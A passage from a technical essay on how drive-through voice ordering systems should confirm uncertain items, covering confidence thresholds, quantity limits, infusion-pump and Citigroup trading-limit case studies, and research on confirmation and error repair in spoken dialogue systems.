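NJFun's reward didn't penalize asking questions, so the system must have skipped some confirmations either because confirming had spoiled correct readings or because of chance differences in the data. A restaurant using this method should subtract something from the reward for each extra question, or the system won't account for the cars waiting behind.

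### Tracking probabilities over several turns

A system can also keep several possible readings and update their probabilities as the conversation continues. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, Williams, Poupart and Young describe a customer who orders a small pepperoni pizza, which the system recognizes with a score of 0.83. When the system asks about the crust, the customer says "Uh just normal", but the system recognizes this as "large normal", with a score of 0.35. A system that stores only one size must either replace "small" with "large" or ignore the new word.

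A system that tracks probabilities multiplies the old probability of each size by how likely the new evidence would be if the customer wanted that size, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the probabilities after the first answer are 0.90 for small and 0.05 each for medium and large. If a low-scoring "large" is three times as likely when the customer wants a large, the probabilities become 0.82, 0.05 and 0.14, and small is still well ahead. If a high-scoring "large" were fifty times as likely, large would rise to 0.72 and small would fall to 0.26, so the system would have good reason to ask.

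The system then chooses the action with the best expected result, taking into account what it might learn from the next answer. It has no fixed cutoff on the recognizer's score, so the same score can lead to different actions depending on the rest of the conversation and how serious a mistake would be. The full version of this approach is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). According to the review *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), exact solutions take too much computation for realistic systems, so developers use approximations.

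Bohus built a simpler version that tracked only the few most likely values of each detail and learned from data how to update them. He tested it with 40 non-native English speakers, half of whom used a version of RoomLine with handwritten update rules instead. Success was 81.3% with the learned updates and 73.7% with the rules, a statistically significant difference after he adjusted for word error rates. The learned updates helped little when recognition was good, but he estimated from a model that at a word error rate of 30% they raised success from 64% to 78%, as much as cutting the error rate to 16% would have.

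Tracking can also make a system more confident in a mistake. If the recognizer wrongly outputs "fifty" twice, a simple update treats the second "fifty" as new evidence, even though it adds little information if the same accent or engine noise caused both errors. The update needs to account for errors with a shared cause. Otherwise, asking the customer to repeat an item could make the system more confident in the wrong quantity.

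### When the scores are wrong

All these calculations depend on an accurate p, but recognizers' scores are often inaccurate. Suppose a recognizer gives a $4 item a score of 0.98, but only 90% of readings with that score are right. With a threshold of 0.972, the system accepts the item at an average cost of $0.40, whereas asking would have cost $0.14.

Chow's rule has the same weakness. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that a single threshold may not be the best choice when the probabilities contain errors. A system should have a higher threshold for categories it is overconfident about and a lower one for those it is underconfident about. In an ordering system, the quantities "fifteen" and "fifty" could have a stricter threshold than "cheeseburger", which is harder to confuse with anything else on the menu.

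Fumera and colleagues compared separate thresholds with a single one for classifying crops in aerial and radar images. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same images they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. A restaurant should choose its thresholds on one set of orders and check them on another.

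A threshold can also stop working when customers or conditions change. RoomLine's scores came from a model trained on earlier calls, in which long sentences were usually requests the system couldn't handle. People in the experiment gave long but reasonable answers, and the system wrongly rejected 17.4% of responses to its opening question, compared with about 2% elsewhere. The best threshold for open questions was 0, largely because it ignored these misleading scores. Noise can cause a similar mismatch because Whisper's calibration varies with the noise level. A drive-through should therefore check its thresholds separately for quiet and busy periods.

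Scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong for particular customers. Suppose that 98.5% of readings with a score of 0.975 are right for most customers, but only 88% are right for the one in ten whose accents the recognizer handles badly. The average is about 97.5%, so the scores look well calibrated and the system accepts every $4 item with that score.

| | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of asking |
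|---|---|---|
| Nine customers in ten | $0.06 | $0.11 |
| The tenth customer | $0.48 | $0.15 |

Accepting is the right choice for most customers, but for the tenth customer it costs three times as much as asking. The calculation also assumes that asking works equally well for everyone. If the recognizer also mishears the tenth customer's corrections, the repair rate will be lower, and the system may need an employee's help.

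Li, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Dialogue Modeling for Speech-Enabled Assistive Technology*, tested a system on seven students and seven residents of a Boston care home. The residents had multiple sclerosis or similar conditions, which can affect speech. Depending on the speaker, the system misunderstood 3.3% to 56.7% of the residents' commands and 0% to 13.3% of the students'. Everyone used two versions of the system for tasks such as checking the lunch menu. One version asked the speaker to repeat any command with a score below 0.75 and kept no memory of earlier attempts, while the other tracked probabilities and asked confirmation questions.

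The residents completed significantly more tasks with the version that tracked probabilities, and it saved the most time for speakers with high error rates. A likely reason is that several uncertain attempts can add up to a clear answer, whereas with a fixed threshold, someone whose scores are always low has to keep repeating the command. A lower threshold might have narrowed the gap, but Li and colleagues didn't try other thresholds.

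An ordering system can adapt in this way without identifying anyone's accent. If a customer has already corrected one item, the system can raise the threshold for the rest of the order, much as NJFun took earlier trouble into account.

When mistakes are very expensive, it is hard to check whether the scores are good enough. A threshold of 0.9994 allows about one error in 1,700 readings. To see ten errors at that rate, a restaurant would have to check about 17,000 high-scoring readings against what customers said. Confirming every $200 order, whatever its score, would be simpler.

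## Limits on quantities and other plausibility checks

In August 2025, news outlets reported on a video of a man ordering 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's voice system. He "seemingly crashed the system", according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1274* adds that the software reportedly stalled and employees had to step in. Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) describes the system as "dutifully processing" such orders, which suggests that it accepted the water. None of these accounts mentions anyone preparing the order, which probably never reached the kitchen.

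The man seems to have meant what he said. *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* (Ha, 2025) reports that he wanted to "bypass" the AI and reach a human, and *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (Cyber Daily, 2025) gives the same motive. If the recognizer wrote "18,000" with a confidence score of 0.99, the score was right. No confidence threshold can catch an order like this, because a threshold only tests whether the system understood the customer. Asking him to confirm might not have helped either, since a prankster can say yes, but a bounds check would have stopped the order.

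Taco Bell's system may already have had a check like this in some places. The Daily Dot's *1,000 waters* describes another video, in which a man says "One thousand waters" and the system replies, "Let me get a team member to help you". He then places a normal order with the employee. The reply could have come from a quantity limit or from a language model that found the request odd.

### Kinds of check

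The limits in this table are made up, but they show how much the checks differ in what they catch.

| Check | Example | Stops 18,000 cups of water? | Stops "fifty nuggets" heard for "fifteen"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap per item | At most 99 of anything | Yes | No |
| Cap from past orders | At most the quantity that covers 99.9% of past orders for the item | Yes | Only if orders for fifty are very rare |
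| Limit on the total price | At most $300 | Not if water is free | No |
| Stock | At most what the restaurant has left | Yes, if the till counts cups | Only if nuggets are running out |
| Forbidden combination | No bacon on ice cream | No | No |

A fixed cap needs no data, but one number rarely suits a whole menu. Ninety-nine sachets of sauce could be a reasonable order, but ninety-nine family meals would use up the kitchen's stock. The software also has to add up separate entries for the same product before checking the cap. In LiveKit's sample code, 18,000 cups of water could be entered as 18,000 items with a quantity of one, each of which would pass the check.

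A restaurant that sets its quantity caps from past orders can choose how many genuine orders to hold up. If 99.9% of past nugget orders were for forty or fewer, a cap of forty should hold up about one in a thousand. A restaurant with 300 nugget orders a day would then hold one up about every three days. New products have no order history, though, and a branch next to a stadium needs different caps from one on a motorway.

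A limit on the total price can catch an order in which no single quantity is absurd. It would also have caught an order at White Castle, in a video that The Daily Dot's *Killing the planet for this* (2025) dates to 6 August 2025. According to BroBible's *White Castle Customer Goes Through Drive-Thru*, the customer had ordered one No. 12 combo, but the screen appeared to show eleven, for $147.60. He asked, "It says $147. Why does it say that?" The system then added 100 No. 7 combos, bringing the total to $15,400. It may have taken "one hundred forty-seven" as an order for a hundred No. 7s. A $300 limit would have caught the second mistake but not the first.

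Stock checks catch orders that the restaurant can't fill, whether or not the customer meant them. They are only as reliable as the stock count, which may be wrong by the end of a busy lunch.

Rules about combinations can catch some errors unrelated to quantity. The BBC reported that a McDonald's customer once got bacon on their ice cream by mistake. In the browser demo of Ahmed and colleagues' pizza parser, one ticket listed two pizzas as a single pizza with "small" as a topping. A rule that toppings must come from a list would flag "small", and whoever checked the ticket might then notice the missing pizza. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and a rule against bacon on ice cream would also flag the orders of the few customers who might want it.

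### Refusing an order or passing it on

A soft limit produces a warning that somebody can override, and a hard limit can't be overridden at that step. The same limit can be hard for the customer and the language model but soft for an employee. An order for 120 nuggets would then go to an employee, who could ask about it and approve it.

Passing a large order to an employee is better than refusing it, because large genuine orders are valuable. If an employee's check costs $1 and a genuine large order brings in $60 of profit, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one in sixty is genuine. The parsers trained by Ahmed and colleagues refused some real orders, including one that began "i'm having a bunch of people over tonight so i need five pizzas". They refused it because of the chatty wording, not the quantity, but a restaurant that did the same would still lose the sale of five pizzas.

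The pseudocode for draft orders needs one more rule to support this. It currently lets a customer's "yes" confirm any doubtful item, including one whose quantity is out of range, so the man at Taco Bell could have confirmed his order for 18,000 cups. The software should mark out-of-range items separately and let only an employee confirm them. A restaurant can also set a second, higher limit that employees can't override, for orders that no branch could fill.

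When an order over the quantity limit is passed to an employee, customers can skip the AI by asking for a very large quantity, as the man who asked for 1,000 waters discovered. Handling these requests takes some staff time, but that costs the restaurant far less than a wrong order for a thousand of something.

### Wrong orders that look normal

If the system mishears "fifteen nuggets" as "fifty", the order passes a cap of 99. Lowering the cap to forty would catch this error, but it would also stop every genuine order for fifty and still miss "fourteen" misheard as "forty" or "thirteen" misheard as "thirty". Any cap that allows orders of fifteen would also miss "fifty" misheard as "fifteen".

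Many of the mistakes customers complain about are of this ordinary size. Fortune (2023) lists nine sweet teas among the unwanted items that customers received from McDonald's automated system. The Daily Dot quotes a Taco Bell customer who asked for onions on a chalupa and got an order for three chalupas.

The best measurements of such mistakes come from typed orders, which rule out mishearing. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, between 4.5% and 21.4% of pizza orders came out well formed but wrong, depending on the model and the notation. For the most accurate combination, 36% of these errors were a wrong number of pizzas or drinks, and a quantity limit would not catch an order for one pizza instead of two.

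Speech recognizers can also get numbers wrong by much larger factors. *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted Whisper to Nepali speech about payments and found that 25 of 60 test utterances had exactly one wrong number. The most common error was an extra or missing zero. An upper limit is likely to catch an extra zero, such as 5,000 transcribed as 50,000, but it cannot catch a missing one, such as 650,000 transcribed as 65,000.

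### Combining the sound with past orders

Instead of comparing a quantity with a fixed cap, a system can combine what it heard with how often people order each quantity. Suppose the sound favours "fifty" over "fifteen" by 0.6 to 0.4, but orders for fifteen nuggets are ten times as common. The system multiplies each number from the sound by how common the quantity is:

- fifty: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- fifteen: 0.4 × 10 = 4

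The chance that the customer said "fifty" is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 4) ≈ 0.13

So "fifteen" has a probability of 87%, even though the sound slightly favoured "fifty". If the system switched to fifteen without asking, it would be wrong for about one in eight customers in this situation. Because 87% is below the earlier threshold of 97.2% for a $4 item, the system should ask whether the order is for fifteen.

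The table shows the chance that the customer said "fifty", which depends heavily on the menu. If a restaurant sells a box of fifty nuggets but no box of fifteen, orders for fifty could easily be more common than orders for fifteen.

| How far the sound favours "fifty" | Fifteen is ten times as common | Equally common | Fifty is ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
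| 0.9 to 0.1 | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A customer who clearly says "fifty" can still get fifty, even when fifteen is much more common. This is an advantage over a cap of forty, which treats a clear "fifty" and a doubtful one the same way.

The calculation requires numbers based only on the sound. A recognizer's scores also depend partly on which words were common in its training data, so multiplying them by the order counts can use some of the same evidence twice. A developer would have to check the combined probabilities against orders whose correct contents are known.

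Records of past orders also include uncorrected mistakes. Suppose customers ask for fifteen nuggets 100 times and fifty nuggets 10 times, and the system mishears five of the fifteens as fifty without anyone correcting it. The records will then contain 95 orders for fifteen and 15 for fifty, a ratio of about six to one instead of ten to one. This raises the estimated chance of "fifty" in the example from 13% to 19%, which makes the system more likely to repeat the same mistake.

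Customers with unusual orders will face more questions than others. Checking a quantity against the rest of the order can avoid some of these questions, since someone who has just asked for twelve burgers is much more likely than the average customer to want fifty nuggets.

### Limits on hospital infusion pumps

Nobody appears to have published data on how many wrong voice orders a quantity limit stops or how many genuine ones it delays. Hospitals have better data from smart infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse enters. The pump's software compares the rate with limits for that drug. The nurse can override the warning at a soft limit, but has to change the rate or cancel at a hard limit.

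Hard limits stop some very large errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined three years of records from an intensive care unit for newborns. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some at 7 to 29 times that maximum. Soft upper limits produced 10,168 warnings. Nurses changed or cancelled the infusion after 2,093 of these and overrode the other 79%.

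Some of the hard stops did not prevent a mistake. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the stops individually and found that 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, the nurses may have set a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster.

Soft limits did worse in a much larger study, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Users overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts that led to a change, and soft limits for 19%.

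That comparison makes hard limits look better than they are, because nobody can override one and the study counted every hard-limit alert as a change. In the newborn unit, changes after soft upper limits outnumbered those after hard ones by 13 to 1. That ratio probably depends a lot on where each hospital sets its limits. High override rates also don't prove that nurses were careless, since a very sick patient may need more than the usual dose.

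In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) entered deliberate mistakes into test pumps to find out which errors dose limits miss. They set each soft limit 10% above the highest usual dose. They used no hard limits because intensive care sometimes requires doses above the usual maximum.

| What they entered | Entries | Entries that set off a warning |
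|---|---|---|
| Usual doses | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times the right rate | 32 | 32 (100%) |
| Two or five times the right rate | 64 | 38 (59%) |
| The rate for a different drug | 98 | 24 (24%) |

The smaller errors got through when the right dose was low. The limit for the painkiller fentanyl was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so a dose of 0.5 could double to 1.0 without a warning. Mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" multiplies a quantity by a little over three, so whether a cap catches it also depends on how far the right quantity is below the cap. Entering a rate for the wrong drug resembles a parser attaching "two" to the cone instead of the scoops, because the number is normal but in the wrong place.

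Counting the errors that limits stop can therefore make the limits look more effective than they are. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a two-year study in which smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors in adult intensive care. But *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a survey of one hospital that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. The surveyors estimated that smart pumps without links to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these errors. The two results are compatible if most wrong rates are within the normal range. A restaurant's caps might likewise stop some absurdly large orders but miss most of the wrong ones.

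Warnings also tend to cluster. A single patient set off 75% of the newborn unit's alerts in one month. Someone ordering for an office could likewise exceed the limit on several items, so it would be better to pass the whole order to an employee than to hold each item separately.

### Citigroup's mistaken share sale

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field. The software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

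The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down, so the field they looked at multiplied 58 million by −1 instead of by the price. It displayed −58,000,000, the number they expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other UK regulator involved, 65 of them were hard-limit warnings. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one button without reading the full list. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

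| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits blocked them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Other controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading software was selling the shares in small portions over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

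One hard limit capped each stock at $2 billion and another capped the number of shares. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The $100 million limit on the total was soft, and its warning didn't include the total because the software had no price data to calculate it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have cancelled the entire sale.

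Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion on the total within two weeks, and cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The $4 billion limit is still about 69 times the intended sale. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the total would have been $580 million, which is below the limit, so the soft warnings would still have mattered.

The case is a good argument for restaurants to limit the whole order as well as each item. It also suggests that the software should hold an order when it can't run a check, for example because the till has stopped sending prices. Citigroup's software deleted the 58 largest problems and released the rest. Ordering software shouldn't do the same when one item exceeds a hard limit, because an absurd quantity is a reason to doubt everything else in the order.

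Splitting an order can also bypass a limit. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order for about 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the limit for a single order, according to the PRA. Employees split it into two smaller purchases but sent only one before the market closed. They also missed that the exchange had rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million. At a drive-through, a customer or a language model could split an order of 120 nuggets into two orders of 60, so the limit should apply to the total ordered from each car.

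Limits also need regular review. Another of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020 the firm raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 sale. A restaurant that raises its nugget cap for a football final should decide in advance when to lower it again.

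## Asking the customer to confirm

When speech recognition is uncertain about part of an order, the system can ask about that part directly, repeat it in the next question, have the customer spell it, read back the whole order, or show the order on a screen. In experiments with older telephone systems, asking directly produced more correct results than repeating the uncertain part in the next question, but usually made calls longer. Unless the customer can tap a screen, all these methods depend on the system recognizing a spoken correction, and corrections are harder to recognize than ordinary speech.

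### Five ways to ask

Suppose the draft order contains fifty nuggets and the customer asked for fifteen.

With explicit confirmation, the system asks "Was that fifty nuggets?" and waits for an answer. If the customer says "No, fifteen", the system asks "So fifteen nuggets?", and the customer says yes. A full question is safer than a clipped "Fifty?", which users in Skantze's research often failed to recognize as a question.

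With implicit confirmation, the system says "Fifty nuggets. What would you like to drink?" This saves a turn if the system heard correctly. If it misheard, the customer has to correct something the system didn't ask about, for example with "No, fifteen nuggets, and a cola". If the customer answers only "A cola", the system has no sign that fifty was wrong.

Spelling breaks a word into letters or a number into digits. To find a loyalty account, the system might ask "Could you spell your surname?" and the customer would answer "S, M, Y, T, H". To check the number of nuggets, it could ask "Is that one-five or five-zero?" because "one-five" and "five-zero" are much harder to confuse than "fifteen" and "fifty".

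A final read-back covers the whole order, including items the system did not flag as uncertain. If the system says "That's two cheeseburgers, one without onions, and fifty nuggets. Is that right?", the customer can answer "No, fifteen nuggets." The customer has to compare a spoken list with what they remember ordering, which gets harder as the order gets longer.

A screen can show "50 nuggets" as soon as the parser adds the item. The customer can then say "That should be fifteen" or, if the screen allows it, tap the number to change it, which avoids the recognizer. But a screen only helps customers who look at it, and talking about what it shows can cause new errors. For example, when the White Castle customer asked why his screen showed $147, the system added a hundred more combos to his order.

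### Explicit and implicit confirmation compared

*Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) compared two versions of a telephone service for Italian train times. One asked yes-or-no questions about what it had recognized, while the other repeated the details in its next question. Twenty members of the public took part in the first trial and fifteen employees of the laboratory in the second, and everyone used both versions. Word accuracy was 52% in the first trial and 60% in the second, which is very poor by today's standards.

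| | Public, explicit | Public, implicit | Staff, explicit | Staff, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that succeeded | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |

Failed calls add to the time it takes to get a successful one. Suppose callers who fail keep calling back, with the same chance of success each time. For the public, each success would then take an average of 6 minutes 46 seconds with explicit confirmation and 6 minutes 32 seconds with implicit. For the staff, whom the system understood better, it would take 5 minutes 20 seconds with explicit confirmation and 3 minutes 35 seconds with implicit. Implicit confirmation would therefore save much less time per success when recognition was worse.

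The two versions differed in other ways. The explicit one answered questions about train services, which made its calls longer. It kept trying when it had trouble understanding, while the implicit one gave up after three requests to repeat and told the caller to contact a human operator. That difference may explain some of the gap in success.

Litman and Pan (1999), in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, ran a similar experiment with TOOT, a telephone guide to US train times. Twenty people made four calls each. Half started with a version that asked specific questions and confirmed every answer explicitly. The other half started with a version that let callers say what they liked. It didn't confirm individual answers but repeated the whole request before searching for trains.

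In each half, five people could switch to a different style during a call by saying "change strategy". People with this option completed 80% of their tasks, compared with 55% for those without it. All five people who had the option and started without confirmation used it in at least one call.

*Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) analysed a larger collection of 152 TOOT calls by 39 students. Some of these calls were to a version of TOOT that used implicit confirmation.

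| Average per task | Explicit | Implicit | No confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 13.4 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| Turns that TOOT misrecognized | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrections by the caller | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Corrections that TOOT misrecognized | 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Skipping confirmation made the calls longer, because callers spent so many turns correcting mistakes. Implicit confirmation gave the shortest calls, but callers preferred explicit confirmation. They rated their likelihood of using such a system in future at 3.5 out of 5 with explicit confirmation, 2.6 with implicit confirmation and 1.7 with none.

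TOOT's explicit version also directed the conversation, so its recognizer had fewer possible answers to choose from at each point. That probably explains much of its lower error rate. A drive-through that opens with "What can I get you?" wouldn't get this benefit just by adding confirmation questions.

### How people answer when the system is wrong

Bohus collected conversations with RoomLine, the conference-room system, that show how often people fail to correct a wrong value. RoomLine confirmed some values explicitly and others implicitly. It also repeated some values in messages that were not designed to confirm them, such as when it told someone who wanted Friday, "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m."

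| How RoomLine repeated the wrong value | Wrong values | Not corrected in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 279 | 29 (10%) |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 118 (52%) |
| Mentioned while giving other information | 457 | 319 (70%) |

RoomLine's users may have noticed mistakes that they didn't correct. They often ignored mistakes that made no difference to their task, such as an unwanted request for a whiteboard. They let 118 wrong values pass after an implicit confirmation but corrected 49 of them later in the call, 47 of which mattered to the task. Only 14 mistakes that mattered were never corrected. Restaurant customers have more reason to object, because they would have to pay for the wrong food and eat it.

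When people do object, they often don't say "no". *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 1999) studied 120 calls to two Dutch train-information systems. When an explicit question contained a mistake, 57% of callers said no, 6% said yes and 37% gave another kind of answer. In RoomLine, most answers of this third kind repeated the correct value, as a customer might answer "Was that fifty nuggets?" with "Fifteen".

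A system that waits for a "no" would therefore miss many objections. Treating every answer except "yes" as a possible objection would have caught 94% of the mistakes in the Dutch calls, and 88% of the objections it flagged would have been real. This supports the rule that only a "yes" can confirm an item. (The true catch rate would be a little lower, because Krahmer and colleagues left out the cases in which callers accepted a mistake.)

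Recognition errors affect even these short answers. When RoomLine asked about a wrong value, 72% of the replies contained a "no" or something similar, but the recognizer's output contained one only 61% of the time. It sometimes turned "yes" and "no" into similar-sounding words such as "this" and "small".

Objections to implicit confirmations are longer and more varied. In the Dutch calls, people used an average of seven words when the system repeated wrong information and three when the information was right. Only 15% of the objections contained a "no", though this figure is based on fewer than thirty replies.

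Simple rules handle these replies badly. After implicit confirmations, RoomLine treated a value as correct unless it recognized a "no" or a new value, which reduced the share of wrong values only from 30.3% to 26.1%. Bohus trained a model to predict whether the value was correct from the reply and the earlier conversation, which reduced the share to 14.0%. A simple rule left 18.3% wrong even with perfect transcripts, because it treated people's silence about a mistake as confirmation.

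### What to do after "no"

A plain "no" can leave it unclear which detail the system got wrong. In an example from Danieli and Gerbino, a caller asks to go from Torino to Milano, and the system recognizes "Torino" as "Trento". It asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano, and the caller says no. Either city could be wrong, so the system next asks only about Trento. After a second "no", it asks where the caller wants to leave from. This takes several turns, but the caller never has to repeat the whole request.

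TOOT shows the risk of starting over when a caller says no. One caller asked for a train from Baltimore to Chicago on Saturday at 8 a.m. TOOT recognized everything correctly except the time, and asked whether to search for trains at around 10. When the caller said no, TOOT discarded the three correct details along with the time and went back to "How may I help you?" The caller repeated the request, but this time TOOT recognized DC, Tuesday and 11:45, so two details that had been correct were now wrong.

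An ordering system can avoid this by following these steps after an objection:

1. Keep the rest of the order as it is, and mark only the disputed reading as rejected.
2. Check whether the same reply contains a replacement. "No, fifteen" should change the quantity of nuggets, not add fifteen more to the fifty.
3. If there is no replacement, ask for the missing detail: "How many nuggets would you like?" If the system doesn't know which detail is wrong, it should ask about them one at a time.
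4. Confirm the new reading, which could also be wrong.
5. After a second failure, change the method by asking for digits, pointing to the screen or calling an employee.

The system should also remember what the customer has rejected. Suppose the sound favoured "fifty" over "fifteen" by 0.6 to 0.4, and the customer then answered "no" to "Was that fifty nuggets?" In RoomLine, the recognizer's output contained a "no" after 61% of questions about wrong values and 1% of questions about right ones. With those rates, the chance that the customer really wants fifty is

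(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.61) ≈ 0.02

If the system asks how many nuggets the customer wants and the recognizer again favours "fifty" by 0.6 to 0.4, the chance rises only to about 4%. The customer has almost certainly said "fifteen" twice, and the system should ask "Was that fifteen?" A system that forgets the "no" would offer fifty again. (This assumes that fifteen and fifty are the only possibilities.)

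### Why "no, fifteen" is hard to recognize

A correction usually repeats the word that the recognizer just got wrong, in the same voice and often with the same background noise. People also change how they speak when they make corrections. In the TOOT calls, corrections were louder than other turns, reached a higher pitch and lasted 1.16 seconds longer on average. Litman and colleagues judged 52% of corrections to be hyperarticulated, or spoken with exaggerated care, compared with 12% of other turns.

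Exaggerated speech would help a human listener, but recognizers are trained mostly on ordinary speech. TOOT misrecognized 70% of hyperarticulated corrections, but it also misrecognized 52% of the others, so exaggeration doesn't fully explain the errors. Newer recognizers may do better, and Litman and colleagues cited signs of this as early as 2006.

The wording of corrections causes problems too. TOOT's recognizer used a separate list of permitted sentences for each kind of question, and the lists made no special allowance for corrections. In an example from Litman and colleagues, TOOT asks for a city, and the caller corrects the departure time before naming New York. No permitted sentence matched such a reply. Modern recognizers don't need these lists, but a parser can still fail if it accepts only "yes" or "no", or only a new item.

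A correction can also contain the wrong value. If the customer says "not fifty, fifteen", the parser has to ignore the first number. In an illustration from Bohus, a flight-booking system asks "Did you say Boston?" and its recognizer returns "no no Austin Aspen" as its best guess and "no not Boston Aspen" as another. The best guess contains two possible cities, though the caller probably named only one. The system lowers the probability of Boston from 0.23 to 0.10, and gives Aspen 0.42 and Austin 0.23. It then continues with "from Aspen … where to?", which gives the caller another chance to object.

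In the TOOT calls, the average error rate rose with each attempt a caller made to correct something, from 43% on the first to 57% on the second and 63% on the third. Repetition itself may not be the cause, because difficult words and speakers are more likely to need a third attempt. Either way, a customer whose correction has failed twice has little reason to expect that saying "fifteen" again will work.

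The system can influence how people correct it. When TOOT asked callers to repeat something, 59% of their corrections were repetitions, compared with 32% when it had misrecognized their speech. The word error rate was 45% for repetitions, 72% for paraphrases and 90% for corrections that added information. A narrow question such as "How many nuggets?" should therefore work better than "Sorry, what was that?", which invites the customer to rephrase the whole order.

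### When the system understood nothing

Sometimes the system has no interpretation to confirm, or has rejected the only one it had. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) compares ten ways of responding in these situations, using the RoomLine conversations. For about half of the 46 users, RoomLine chose among the ten at random. The table lists seven of the ten and how often RoomLine correctly understood the user's next turn after each.

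| RoomLine's response | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64% |
| Explain the situation and give sample answers | 59% |
| Give sample answers only | 57% |
| Repeat the question | 49% |
| Say that it may not have understood | 36% |
| Ask the user to repeat the answer | 34% |
| Stay silent | 31% |

Asking people to repeat themselves was one of the worst responses, though it is probably the most natural. Only 31% of replies to this request were exact repetitions.

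Moving on worked best because the next question was often easier. If RoomLine couldn't tell whether somebody wanted a small room or a large one, it suggested a particular room. A drive-through could ask about drinks and return to the nuggets later, when there may be less engine noise. Unlike RoomLine, it can't drop the first question, so the item has to stay unconfirmed until the customer answers.

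For the other users, a person listened to the call and chose the response. Asking users to repeat themselves then worked 53% of the time, presumably because the person did so after problems such as a passing noise, not when the user had said something RoomLine couldn't handle. Non-native speakers completed 57% of their tasks with this help and 32% without it, while native speakers completed 85% either way. Software might not choose as well, because the person could hear what users said.

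Bohus and Rudnicky also estimated how much each kind of failure reduced the chance of completing a task. A turn that RoomLine misunderstood did about 2.2 times as much damage as one it didn't understand at all. This is a reason for an ordering system with only a weak guess to ask the customer rather than act on it.

### A test of current voice agents

Voice agents now recognize speech far better than TOOT or RoomLine did, but they still often fail to repair mistakes. In *Tau-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested four voice model configurations on 200 short telephone tasks: OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning and with very high reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast.

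In each task, the agent had to collect a value missing from a database. The values were of ten types, including dates, phone numbers, email addresses and names of medicines, and half of each type were chosen to be difficult. The agent could submit its answer only once, and passed only if it was exactly right. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty came from the speech.

A language model with a synthetic voice played the caller. Ray and Barres ran every task in three sound conditions:

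- regular calls
- calls with background noise, sudden bursts of sound, gaps and muffled speech
- calls with interruptions, murmurs such as "mm-hmm" and restarted sentences

They also compared two sets of instructions. The first told the agent that the value had to be exactly right and suggested checking it letter by letter if unsure, but left that decision to the agent. The second required the agent to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back to the caller, correct any mistakes, and get confirmation before submitting it. There were 4,800 calls in total across the four configurations, three conditions and two sets of instructions.

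| | Agent decides how to check | Prescribed procedure |
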